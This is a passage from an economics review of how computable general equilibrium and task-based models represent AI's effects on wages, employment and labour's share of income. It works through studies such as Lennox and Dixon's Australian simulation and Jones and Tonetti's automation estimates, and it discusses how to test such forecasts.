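Calibration creates a related problem. As shown earlier, raising AI's share leaves output unchanged at base-year inputs. In terms of tasks, this amounts to assuming that machines and workers cost exactly the same for each task, so every automation technology is "so-so" by construction, displacing workers without saving anything. Restrepo's approach describes an automation technology with two numbers, the share of tasks it takes from workers and the cost it saves on those tasks. If a modeller changes only a CES weight, they set the task share but leave the cost saving to depend on the choice of units.

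Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, assume the opposite, that capital is cheaper than labour in every task it can do. They estimate a model of American workers' careers and use language models to judge which tasks AI can automate. AI can also make workers more productive in a task or simplify it, which means reducing the skill it requires. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent. The ratio of wages near the top of the distribution to wages near the bottom falls by 24 percent, mainly because simplification lets less skilled workers compete for better jobs.

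When Althoff and Reichardt added costs of adopting AI, based on who uses it today, the average wage gain shrank from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. Adoption evidently affects the result too much for a model to simply assume that AI is worth adopting. A more convincing model would have firms compare the costs for each task and decide whether to use AI.

### Three ways to do a task in Australia

Lennox and Dixon's CGE model of Australia does this for 97 occupations in 45 industries. Each occupation in each industry performs a continuum of tasks. A worker can do a task alone or with AI services (augmentation), or equipment can do it with AI services (automation). Each method uses its inputs in fixed proportions, and firms choose the cheapest method for each task.

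For example, suppose an unaided worker costs $100 for a task, the equipment that could replace the worker also costs $100, and either augmenting the worker or automating the task requires another $10 of AI services. If AI makes the worker 50 percent more productive, augmentation costs $110/1.5, or about $73, for the same output. If automation is only 30 percent more productive than the unaided worker, it costs about $85, so the firm chooses augmentation. If neither method improves productivity by more than 10 percent, the worker continues without AI.

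The model is a conventional nest above the level of tasks. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 both between tasks and between the combined tasks and other capital, such as buildings. Firms use materials in fixed proportions to output. AI services are a fixed bundle of existing products: 35 percent imported machinery, 30 percent computer services (two-thirds of them imported), 21 percent internet and telecommunications, and 14 percent electricity and other utilities. Greater use of AI can therefore raise the price of electricity and other inputs, which makes AI more expensive.

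The productivity of the two AI methods, augmentation and automation, varies across tasks according to Fréchet distributions with a shape parameter of 5. Their productivities are correlated because tasks that suit augmentation also tend to suit automation. Lennox and Dixon set the general level of productivity using scores that a government agency, Jobs and Skills Australia, published for each occupation. The agency had language models judge whether AI could help with, or take over, each task in the occupation's official description. Weighted by employment, the average score is 0.64 for augmentation and 0.38 for automation. Keyboard operators score 0.80 for augmentation and 0.87 for automation.

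Lennox and Dixon interpret an AI method's score as the fraction of tasks for which firms would choose that method if AI services were free and the other AI method did not exist. At the average automation score, the distribution then implies that equipment would be at least twice as productive as a worker in only about 1.5 percent of tasks. These rare large gains strongly influence the results.

The model's σ is not constant at 1 + α, because only the AI methods have Fréchet productivities, while the productivity of unaided workers is the same in every task. In an occupation with the average augmentation score and no automation, a 1 percent fall in the cost of augmented work relative to unaided work raises the ratio of augmented to unaided tasks by about 5 percent when AI is so expensive that firms rarely use it, and by about 8 percent when AI services are almost free. A 1 percent change in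 the cost of augmentation relative to automation changes the ratio of augmented to automated tasks by about 12.5 percent. In a shorter version of the study, *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia* (2026), Lennox and Dixon note that the cost of the combined tasks responds more to prices than it would in a conventional CES function.

### What the Australian model predicts

Lennox and Dixon compare a projection of the Australian economy to 2050 without generative AI to an economy that has fully adopted the technology. They interpret the difference as the effect of roughly two decades of adoption. They also assume that AI abroad raises demand for Australian exports by 10 percent.

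Real GDP rises by 29.8 percent, but consumption rises by only 16.2 percent, because investment has to grow from 34.5 to 40.7 percent of GDP to maintain the larger stock of equipment and buildings. Only about a third of the GDP gain, 10.1 percentage points, comes directly from higher productivity in tasks. Nearly all the rest comes from additional capital, which is available in the model at a fixed rate of return. If Australians or foreign investors were unwilling to provide it at that rate, the gain would be smaller.

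Firms augment 46.7 percent of the tasks that people did before and automate 9.1 percent. The automated share is far below the average automation score of 0.38, mainly because augmentation is cheaper for most tasks that suit both methods. Treating the automation scores as a forecast of lost work would overstate automation about fourfold.

Labour's share of GDP falls from 60.0 to 52.4 percent. By a rough calculation, total wages rise by about 13 percent and income from capital by about 54 percent. Real wages rise in nearly every occupation, most in manual jobs and least in clerical ones, and fall slightly for keyboard operators. The larger shift in income shares is from workers to owners of capital, as inequality between occupations hardly changes. The Gini index, which is zero when all occupations pay the same, rises from 0.155 to 0.163.

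Employment falls by up to 22 percent in some lower-skilled office occupations and rises by up to 13 percent in some manual ones. These net changes are the result of much larger movements in both directions. The table shows these movements in thousands of workers, out of a workforce of 17.3 million.

| Occupation group | Change at constant output | Change from growth in output | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
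| Managers | −949 | +992 | +42 |
| Professionals | −1,792 | +1,713 | −78 |
| Technicians and trades | −513 | +638 | +124 |
| Community and personal services | −228 | +224 | −4 |
| Clerical and administrative | −629 | +441 | −187 |
| Sales | −177 | +154 | −23 |
| Machine operators and drivers | −259 | +334 | +75 |
| Labourers | −133 | +185 | +52 |
| Total | −4,684 | +4,684 | 0 |

If output stayed constant, firms would need 4.7 million fewer workers, or 27 percent of the workforce. Since machines take over only 9.1 percent of tasks, much of this saving must come from augmentation, which lets fewer people do the same work. For example, AI mostly augments the work of professionals, but their employment still falls slightly because output does not grow enough to offset the labour saved.

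The two totals cancel exactly because the model fixes total employment. The simulation can therefore indicate which occupations grow or shrink relative to others, but not whether output would grow fast enough to re-employ 4.7 million people under a different closure. It also leaves out retraining costs and legal limits on the use of AI, and its scores are based on written task descriptions that may miss much of what workers do.

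In Lennox and Dixon's model, labour's share falls by 7.6 percentage points because equipment takes over tasks and the economy accumulates capital to do them. Both of the model's main production elasticities are 0.5. In a two-input CES function with the same elasticity but no task structure, cheaper AI would have raised labour's share. Their model has no new tasks for people, which Restrepo identifies as a force that can raise labour's share again, so the fall may be too large.

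## What happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do new tasks

A CES function with fixed weights can represent a fall in the price of AI, but not a sudden change in which tasks AI can do at all. The two often happen together, because a new AI model may be both cheaper and more capable. When they do, even a modeller who knows the right elasticity can get the direction of the effects on jobs and wages wrong.

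Suppose an activity combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI does 5 percent of them at the same unit cost as a worker, so it makes up 5 percent of costs. The price of AI then halves and AI becomes able to do 40 percent of the tasks, while wages stay the same. The table compares a CES function, calibrated to the base year and given the correct σ of 0.5, with a task model that includes the new tasks. The last row assumes that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1 percent.

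| | CES function with base-year weights | Task model |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of cost (from 5%) | 3.6% | 32% |
| Cost per unit of output | −2.9% | −22% |
| Labour per unit of output | −1.5% | −44% |
| Employment | +1.5% | −28% |

The CES function predicts a smaller role for AI and slightly more jobs, whereas in the task model AI's share grows more than sixfold and over a quarter of jobs disappear.

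Estimating σ from these events leads to the opposite mistake. AI's price has halved and spending on it relative to labour has risen ninefold. An analyst who attributes the whole rise to the lower price solves 2^(σ−1) = 9 and gets a σ of about 4.2. If the price halves again but AI can do no new tasks, a σ of 4.2 implies that AI's share of cost will rise to 81 percent and labour per unit of output will fall by 81 percent. In the task model, AI's share falls to 25 percent and labour per unit of output falls by only 9 percent.

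No constant σ can fit both halvings, because relative spending rises ninefold in the first and falls by 29 percent in the second. The analyst could find the right value with data on whether people or AI did each task. They would compare spending on AI for the original 5 percent of tasks with spending on labour for the 60 percent that people did throughout. That ratio falls by 29 percent with each halving, which gives the correct σ of 0.5.

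American data on computers show a similar reversal. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing became cheaper in both periods, so with fixed technology a constant σ would have moved the share in only one direction. Jones and Tonetti take the decline as evidence that σ is below one. The earlier rise fits a period when firms found many new uses for computers, although the dot-com investment boom may also explain it.

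They also estimate how much past growth a model with fixed tasks would miss. In their task model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. If machines had kept improving at their actual rates but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour do not explain.

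The 87 percent estimate depends on how many tasks machines took over, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call the measurement heroic. By this measure, the share of automated tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation was half as fast, the minimum gap between productivity growth in machines' tasks and in workers' tasks shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

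Jones and Tonetti also prove that when automation is gradual, switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gains come later, as the machine improves. By contrast, in the example above, AI already costs half as much as a worker when it becomes able to do the new tasks, so firms save money immediately.

### An elasticity that changes as AI spreads

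The elasticity can also change without a jump in AI capability. Lashkari and colleagues include a fixed cost of applying AI to each task in their model, and find that the elasticity between labour and computer vision falls from above one to below one as automation increases. Labour's share of income therefore falls at first and then recovers.

Suppose labour initially accounts for 90 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour, σ, is 2. If the price of AI halves twice, labour's share falls to 69 percent. If σ then drops to 0.5 and the price halves twice more, labour's share rises to 82 percent. A modeller who estimated σ in the early years and kept it at 2 would have predicted a fall to 36 percent.

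The task model may explain why σ drops. As AI spreads, fewer tasks cost about the same to do with AI as with a worker, so σ approaches the lower elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Lashkari and colleagues project that 23 percent of American firms, with 60 percent of employment, will use computer vision by 2035. The employment share is much higher because large firms can spread the fixed cost over more work. In an earlier draft of theirs, real wages rise throughout and output is about 7 percent higher by 2075. The labour share therefore falls and recovers while workers' pay is rising.

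A CGE modeller could represent this by making σ depend on AI's current cost share, as trade modellers have done for small trade flows. But the modeller would have to know in advance how σ will fall, and Lashkari and colleagues derived a path only for computer vision. That path also depends on a steady decline in computing costs, so it would not cover a new kind of AI that brought a new set of tasks close to being worth automating.

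### Tasks that firms automate together

A small improvement in AI can cause a large reorganisation of work if tasks depend on one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* treats production as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, it passes each result straight to the next step, and a worker checks only the final output. A longer chain reduces checking but is more likely to contain a mistake.

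Suppose an analyst's job has five steps that each take 10 minutes by hand. Checking AI's output takes 12 minutes, however many steps it covers. If any step fails, AI repeats the whole chain and the analyst checks it again. If AI succeeds at each step with probability p, a chain of n steps takes 12/p^n minutes of the analyst's time on average. The table shows the fastest arrangement, ignoring the cost of AI.

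| Success rate per step | Steps done by AI | Analyst's time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 50 |
| 73% | 0 | 50 |
| 74% | 3 | 49.6 |
| 75% | 4 | 47.9 |
| 78% | 5 | 41.6 |
| 90% | 5 | 20.3 |

Raising the success rate from 60 to 73 percent moves no more work to AI, but raising it another five points moves the whole job. The amount of work done by AI jumps, while the analyst's time falls smoothly because the old and new arrangements take equally long at each switch. Estimates of σ would therefore be close to zero in one year and very large in the next.

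The example also breaks the rule that each task goes to either AI or workers, whichever does it more cheaply. Checking AI's work on a single step takes longer than doing the step by hand, so AI is given steps only as part of a chain.

The paper tests the theory with records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. AI tends to do adjacent steps, and it is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring ones. A language model supplied the order of the steps, which may not match how people work. The results support the idea of chains, but they do not show that firms reorganise suddenly at a threshold.

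Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a fixed sequence. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, so one badly done task spoils the product. A worker who gives a task to a machine has more time for the remaining tasks.

Suppose a product has three tasks and is worth $2,700 times the three qualities multiplied together. The quality of each task the worker does equals the fraction of the day spent on it. Working alone, the worker spends a third of the day on each task and produces $100 a day. A machine that does one task at a quality of 0.5 costs $250 a day. After paying for machines, the firm has $88 left with one and $175 with two, so it should buy two, even though buying only one would leave it worse off than buying none. If machine quality improves gradually from zero, the firm goes straight from no machines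 to two when quality reaches 0.47.

Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise labour income because the worker's remaining task becomes much more valuable. They conclude that the usual measures of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

### The tasks that remain

Tasks that AI cannot do limit how much the economy gains from those it can. Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. If the output of all the other tasks stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

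(1/(1 − s))^(σ_task/(1 − σ_task)),

where σ_task is the elasticity between tasks. The table applies this formula to software, with about 2 percent of American GDP, and to cognitive work that people could do remotely, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third.

| Gain in GDP | σ_task = 0.3 | σ_task = 0.5 | σ_task = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite productivity in software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Infinite productivity in cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

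These gains are small partly because the people who used to do the automated work add nothing elsewhere. Suppose they could do the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them. If labour and capital in the rest of the economy each receive a third of total income, the supply of labour there doubles. With σ_task at 0.3 and the same capital, GDP would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. In this example, how well displaced workers can do other jobs, such as an accountant working as an electrician, therefore affects GDP more than raising AI's productivity from very high to infinite.

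Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, letting AI speed up research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite income is a result of the equations, not a literal forecast, but the difference between the two simulations shows how much the results depend on the assumed rate of improvement.

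Labour's eventual share of income depends on what happens to the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero. If machines take over every task by some date, capital's share rises to 100 percent. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, capital's share stays near 36 percent. In the slower simulation, income follows almost the same path in all three cases for about 75 years, so a modeller with decades of good data on growth still could not tell which case to expect.

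Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will arrive late, because growth accelerates only after AI has removed the vast majority of bottlenecks. This conclusion depends on σ_task staying well below one. Firms may avoid a bottleneck by redesigning a product so that it no longer needs the task, but a fixed elasticity of 0.3 allows for little of this.

### How gradual the change could be

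The best evidence for gradual change is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). They gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work and collected over 60,000 evaluations from people with experience of the job. An answer counted as a success if the evaluator thought a manager would accept it without edits.

Mertens and colleagues find that AI advances like a "rising tide" rather than in "crashing waves". In crashing waves, AI would succeed at nearly all tasks up to a certain length and fail at nearly all longer ones, and each new model would move that limit. They find that making a task ten times as long reduces the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60 percent. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of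 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

However, a rising tide could still lead many firms to adopt AI at once. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. A 24-hour task is about eight doublings longer than a five-minute one, so on average AI reaches the same success rate on 24-hour tasks about 22 months after it does on five-minute ones. If firms wait until AI is, for example, 90 percent reliable, a very wide range of work could become worth automating at almost the same time. Differences between occupations and firms, and the time it takes to reorganise, would spread adoption out.

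Success may depend more on task length than the study measured, because evaluators estimated how long each task takes, and random errors in those estimates weaken the measured link. The study also covers only tasks that an earlier language model had judged suitable for AI.

Costs give firms another reason to automate gradually. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that good accuracy is fairly cheap but that near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. A firm often does best to automate part of the work and leave the difficult cases to people. For computer vision, they estimate that the work individual firms would find worth automating accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for tasks the technology could affect.

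That figure assumes that each firm pays for its own system. When many firms share one through a subscription, Li and colleagues find that much more automation becomes worthwhile and that firms typically automate most of a task. Companies already buy most general-purpose AI this way. The developer has paid for training before the first customer signs up, and an improved model reaches every customer at once. Fixed costs are therefore a better reason to expect slow change in specialised machine vision than in office work. Wensu Li and Neil Thompson worked on both of these studies and on Lashkari and colleagues' model, so the studies are not independent.

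An industry or economy can change smoothly even if each firm changes abruptly, because firms that differ in how well they use AI cross their thresholds at different times. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* uses these differences to derive a CES function for the whole economy. A modeller can therefore use a smooth function for an industry of thousands of firms, but has less reason to do so for an industry of five.

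The last stages of automation may also be slow. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that improves with the data firms generate. In the model, even when the economy eventually automates every task, the share of tasks done by people declines ever more slowly, following a power law. This result concerns the long run, so automation could still be rapid at first.

Recent figures from an AI company show much faster progress than Mertens and colleagues found. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents do its own research work. In October 2026, working without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success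 Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

At OpenAI, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) on the shorter tasks nearly tripled in seven months, compared with a rise of about 40 percent a year in Mertens and colleagues' data. Doubling the length of a task reduced the odds by 37 percent at OpenAI in October and by about 8 percent in Mertens and colleagues' survey, so OpenAI's figures look more like a wave. But they come from one company that builds the agents it uses, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October.

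The agents' success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 46 percent average therefore does not mean that agents can take over 46 percent of every researcher's job.

Even so, progress at this speed would make an estimate of σ meaningless. Suppose a company gave agents exactly the share of tasks they can complete unaided, and the price of AI fell by 24.5 percent a year, the rate Bontadini and colleagues estimated for tokens. The price would fall by 15 percent in seven months. If tasks combine with an elasticity of 0.5, an analyst who ignored the new abilities would infer a σ of about 7.

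### Adding new abilities to a CGE model

Modellers can represent new abilities in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the modeller has to know beforehand.

| Method | What the modeller supplies | What the model determines |
|---|---|---|
| Latent technology | Inputs and cost of the AI method, when it becomes possible, and how fast it can expand | When and how widely firms adopt it |
| Cost-neutral shift | Size of the shift and the prices at which it leaves cost unchanged | Effects on output, prices and wages |
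| Imposed automation path | Share of tasks AI takes over each year and the saving on each | Effects on output, prices and wages |
| Automation driven by computing power | Computing power needed to automate tasks, returns to research and limits on investment | Share of tasks automated, investment and output |

Latent technologies come from energy models, which have to include power plants that nobody had built by the base year. *Advanced Technologies in Energy-Economy Models for Climate Change Assessment* (Morris, Reilly and Chen, 2014) describes how EPPA, a CGE model of the world economy developed at MIT, represents them. Each latent technology has its own list of inputs and a markup, which is its cost relative to the conventional technology in the base year. Advanced nuclear power has a markup of 1.47, so it starts 47 percent more expensive than coal power. The model leaves it unused until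 the price of electricity covers its cost. Engineering studies can supply the inputs, as *Representing energy technologies in top down economic models* (2004) shows for power plants that capture carbon dioxide.

An AI modeller could give bookkeeping a second production method in the same way. Suppose the AI method costs 47 percent more than human bookkeepers in the base year, and AI services account for 60 percent of its cost. With other prices unchanged, firms would start using it once the price of AI had fallen by 53 percent. Adding a second method lets AI use start from zero, whereas in a CES function a zero share for AI stays at zero forever. For work that AI cannot yet do, the modeller also needs to set a date when the AI method becomes available. IAMC's *Technological change*, part of a consortium's documentation of climate-economy models, notes that some of EPPA's latent technologies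 may not be technically or economically feasible until later years.

Two methods with identical output are perfect substitutes, so small cost differences can decide which one takes over. When Morris and colleagues raised the markup on advanced nuclear by about 5 percent, from 1.47 to 1.55, gas plants with carbon capture expanded greatly in a simulation that nuclear power had previously dominated. Projections of whether AI takes over bookkeeping could be similarly sensitive, and nobody knows the cost of AI bookkeeping in 2035 to within 5 percent.

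EPPA slows the switch to a new technology by requiring a scarce input that only that technology uses, which represents things like trained specialists and suitable sites. The supply of this input starts small and grows as the industry expands. Firms can grow faster by substituting other inputs for it, with an elasticity of 0.3, but this raises their costs. Morris and colleagues set the growth rate using the output of American nuclear plants from 1970 to 1987.

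For AI, the scarce input might be chips, electricity or people who can redesign a company's work. The modeller would need a different historical example, because a software company can release a new AI model to millions of customers in a day. The spread of cloud computing may be a better guide, though it required less reorganisation than handing work to AI agents does.

A cost-neutral shift is simpler and does not require a second production method. The modeller raises the use of AI and lowers that of labour so that cost stays the same at chosen prices. Australian CGE modellers call this a twist. If AI makes up a share s of costs, a 1 percent twist raises AI per unit of output by (1 − s) percent and lowers labour per unit of output by s percent.

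The result depends on the prices at which the modeller applies the twist. In the example at the start of this section, AI and workers cost the same at first. If the modeller applies a twist at those prices to raise AI's share to 40 percent and then halves the price of AI, the CES function gives exactly the task model's results. If the modeller halves the price first and then applies a twist to raise AI's share to 32 percent, cost falls by only 2.9 percent instead of 22 percent. The choice of prices is therefore an assumption about how much AI saves on the new tasks, and modellers should state it as one.

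With an imposed path, the modeller enters the share of tasks that AI takes over each year, as the WTO's economists did. The modeller can base the path on tests of what AI can do, but those tests do not measure which tasks firms will choose to automate. In Lennox and Dixon's model, firms automated far fewer tasks than the automation scores suggested. An imposed path also does not respond to prices, so if a shortage of chips made AI more expensive, firms in the model would go on automating at the same rate.

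Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the imposed path with one that depends on computing power. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. The compute used to train and run AI determines what share of tasks AI can do and how much work it can supply in each. Greater output then pays for further investment. The most important input is the compute that full automation would require, which users have to choose because it cannot yet be determined from data.

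*GATE* offers two extreme assumptions about displaced workers, that they move smoothly into the remaining tasks or that they leave the labour force for good. In the earlier example of infinitely productive cognitive work, GDP rises by 48 percent under the first assumption and 19 percent under the second.

The model leaves out new tasks for people and does not distinguish manual work from cognitive work. It reduces progress in algorithms to a single number, so it could not represent agents that are good at monitoring training runs but poor at writing the code that serves models. Other economic models can use its AI development component, but a CGE modeller would still have to decide which industries and occupations lose tasks first.

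## How far the forecasts can be tested

No economy has yet adopted AI as fully as the simulated ones, so nobody can check a long-run forecast against its outcome. Modellers can change their assumptions to see how far the results move, and they can compare earlier CGE forecasts with what happened. Early data on AI prices, incomes and employment also allow limited tests.

### What a sensitivity test covers

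Most sensitivity tests change one parameter, solve the model again and compare the results. This shows which parameters matter but not how they interact. Suppose AI makes up 5 percent of an industry's costs, and the price of AI then halves while the wage stays fixed. If σ and the price elasticity of demand, η, are both 1, employment does not change. It falls by 26 percent if only σ is raised to 4, and rises by 7 percent if only η is raised to 3. These two effects add up to a fall of 19 percent, but employment falls by 9.5 percent when both parameters are raised together.

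A modeller can capture such interactions by drawing all the uncertain parameters from probability distributions, solving the model for each draw and reporting the spread of results. Lecca, Swales and Turner did this in their model of Scotland. But the spread depends on the distributions, and none of their elasticities exceeded 1.2, so their results do not cover cases where two inputs are close substitutes.

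Neither method helps if the function is wrong. In an earlier example, AI's price halved while the share of tasks it could do rose from 5 to 40 percent. In a CES function with base-year weights, labour per unit of output falls by between 0.7 and 9.3 percent when σ is drawn from between 0.25 and 2. In the task model, it falls by 44 percent. A thousand draws of σ would therefore produce a narrow range that excludes the correct figure, and the modeller would have to run a different kind of model to discover the error.

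### Where the Australian model keeps its substitutability

Lennox and Dixon ran nine variants of their simulation, and the gain in Australian GDP ranged from 18.3 to 45.9 percent, compared with 29.8 percent in the main run. Raising the elasticities between tasks, and between tasks and other capital, from 0.25 to 0.75 changed the gain by only 2.6 percentage points. Extending AI to work that machines already did added 1.3 points. Lowering the shape parameter α from 7 to 3, which makes very large productivity gains more common, more than doubled the GDP gain.

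These results do not show that substitutability is unimportant, because the model represents much of it through the distribution of productivity gains. A second parameter, θ, measures how far the tasks that suit augmentation also suit automation. When the cost of augmentation changes by 1 percent relative to the cost of automation, the ratio of augmented to automated tasks changes by α × θ percent. The table shows this response alongside the results. Its third column is calculated from the distribution for an occupation with the average augmentation score of 0.64.

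| Setting | Response to a 1% change in relative cost | Tasks where AI could at least double a worker's productivity | Tasks augmented | Tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run (α = 5, θ = 2.5) | 12.5% | 3.1% | 46.7% | 9.1% |
| α = 3 | 7.5% | 12.0% | 48.4% | 11.7% |
| α = 7 | 17.5% | 0.8% | 42.5% | 6.5% |
| θ = 1.67 | 8.3% | 3.1% | 45.6% | 12.5% |
| θ = 5 | 25% | 3.1% | 49.4% | 4.9% |

All of these variants change how readily firms switch between methods. Changing α also changes the size of the largest productivity gains, which is probably why a lower α raises GDP so much even though firms respond less to costs. Changing θ leaves the distribution of gains for each AI method unchanged and alters only how much the two methods' gains overlap. Raising θ to 5 makes augmentation and automation closer substitutes and substantially reduces the GDP gain, so this kind of substitutability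 matters even for GDP.

The range of conventional elasticities also stops at 0.75, which leaves out the most important threshold, 1, where the effect of cheaper AI on income shares changes direction. GDP is also a weak test, because an elasticity can have little effect on GDP and a large effect on jobs. In the industry above, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the cost saving only from 2.7 to 3.1 percent, but more than triples the labour saved per unit of output, from 0.7 to 2.4 percent.

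Lennox and Dixon's employment results support the same conclusion. Changing α mostly scales the gains and losses of all occupations up or down together, while changing θ alters who gains and loses. A lower θ moves more workers between occupations overall, but some clerical jobs lose fewer workers than they would if all gains and losses were simply scaled up.

### Three values of σ in the American model

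Luduvice and Pinheiro varied σ directly, comparing their estimate of 0.89 with two values at which AI and the composite of graduates and equipment are gross substitutes.

| σ | Output after AI's price halves | Output after the price halves and AI's weight doubles | Graduate pay relative to other workers', before and after both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | +1.00% | −0.01% | 1.82 → 1.78 |
| 1.20 | +0.60% | −0.66% | 1.86 → 1.81 |
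| 1.49 | +0.36% | −1.07% | 1.89 → 1.83 |

Cheaper AI raises output less when σ is higher. Luduvice and Pinheiro attribute this to AI replacing graduates and equipment instead of making them more productive. But in the calibrated share form, a higher σ always increases the saving from a price cut, because firms can make more use of the cheaper input.

The initial economy is a more likely cause. Luduvice and Pinheiro kept AI's weight the same and solved for a new initial economy at each σ, which is why relative pay differs even before the shock. Doubling the weight reduces output at all three values of σ, which suggests that the economy has less AI than composite, measured in the model's units. If so, with the weight fixed, AI's initial share of income is smaller when σ is above one than when it is below one, and a cut in AI's price therefore raises output less. To isolate the effect of σ,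 they would have to recalibrate the weight each time so that AI's initial income share stayed the same.

The combined effect of both changes is also sensitive to how quickly AI capital wears out. With σ at 0.89, raising the share that wears out each year from 10 to 25 percent moved the effect from +0.33 to −0.42 percent of output.

### How earlier CGE forecasts turned out

Kehoe found that the models that underestimated NAFTA's effect on trade also failed to predict much of the variation between sectors. The sectoral failure is more worrying for AI, because the reason to use a detailed model is to distinguish between industries or occupations. Kehoe and colleagues found that such models often predicted sectoral effects poorly for other trade reforms too.

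In a talk that the Dallas Fed summarised, Kehoe used Spain's entry into the European Union to show that computable general equilibrium models can do a good job, and he attributed their weakness to economists' poor understanding of international trade. Kehoe and colleagues think newer trade theory can improve the predictions, but concede that the models need more work before policymakers can fully trust them.

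Dixon and Rimmer (2009) ran a more detailed test in *Forecasting with a CGE model*. They used USAGE, a CGE model of the United States, to forecast the output of 503 commodities from 1998 to 2005 with only the information available in 1998. They first worked out how technology, tastes and trade had shifted between 1992 and 1998, then assumed that most of these shifts would continue. They used official forecasts for GDP, energy and other broad totals.

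The model's forecasts of commodity output in 2005 differed from the actual levels by 18.9 percent on average. Extending each commodity's earlier growth would have given an average error of about 33 percent, so the model's error was 42 percent smaller. Dixon and Rimmer then replaced their assumptions with what had actually happened, one group of assumptions at a time.

| Information in the forecast | Average error |
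|---|---|
| Only what forecasters knew in 1998 | 18.9% |
| Adding actual macroeconomic and energy outcomes | 17.7% |
| Adding actual shifts in trade | 11.6% |
| Adding actual changes in technology and tastes | 4.6% |
| Adding everything else | 0 |

Dixon and Rimmer admit that 18.9 percent seems large when GDP grew by 21.6 percent, but point out that growth varied across commodities from a 66 percent fall for slippers to a 218 percent rise for computer peripherals. They think the trade forecasts have the most room for improvement. Commodities whose exports had grown quickly before 1998 were no more likely than others to have fast export growth afterwards, so extending the old trends was bound to forecast exports poorly.

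The comparison with simple trends reasonably supports using the model to forecast, but the later rows of the table are much weaker evidence that its elasticities are right. Dixon and Rimmer calculate changes in technology by finding the changes that make the model match the data, so a wrong elasticity produces an offsetting error in the estimated technology changes. As with estimates of σ from a single economy's history, many combinations of elasticity and technology reproduce the past perfectly but predict different effects from cheaper machines.

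AI makes this problem harder, because a forecaster who used the same method in 2022 would have extended technological trends from years when firms used almost no generative AI. USAGE forecast output by commodity with some success, but that is little guide to how well such a model would forecast jobs by occupation.

### AI's rental price and its share of income

Economists can follow the variables that σ links instead of waiting for a forecast to come true. Bontadini and colleagues propose two indicators, the rental price of AI capital and its share of income. In their framework, the rental price shows how quickly the industry that produces AI is improving. When growth is steady, AI's price relative to other goods falls at about the difference between productivity growth in that industry and in the industries that use AI, whatever the value of σ. σ then determines whether AI's income rises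 or falls relative to labour's.

Haskel (2026), one of the paper's authors, summarises a version presented in May in which the quality-adjusted price falls by 30 percent, presumably per year. The table shows how three years at that rate would change AI's income if that income started at 1 percent of labour's and wages stayed the same. In the last column, AI also becomes able to do new tasks, which would double relative spending on it even at constant prices.

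| σ | AI income relative to labour income, same tasks | AI income relative to labour income, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59% | 1.17% |
| 0.89 | 0.89% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 5.8% |

A rise in AI's share is compatible with any σ, because new tasks can increase the share even when σ is below one. But if the share fell while the price of AI was also falling, σ would probably be below one, provided that the data included payments for cloud services and firms had had time to reorganise.

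The data are not yet good enough to test the forecasts. Bontadini and colleagues added American firms' cloud payments to the income of digital capital, which appreciably raised digital capital's share of income outside the software industry. But they could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, so the adjusted series does not show how AI's own share is changing.

### What has happened to employment

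The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. Luduvice and Pinheiro report that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI, even after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports signs that the impact is falling disproportionately on the youngest workers in exposed occupations.

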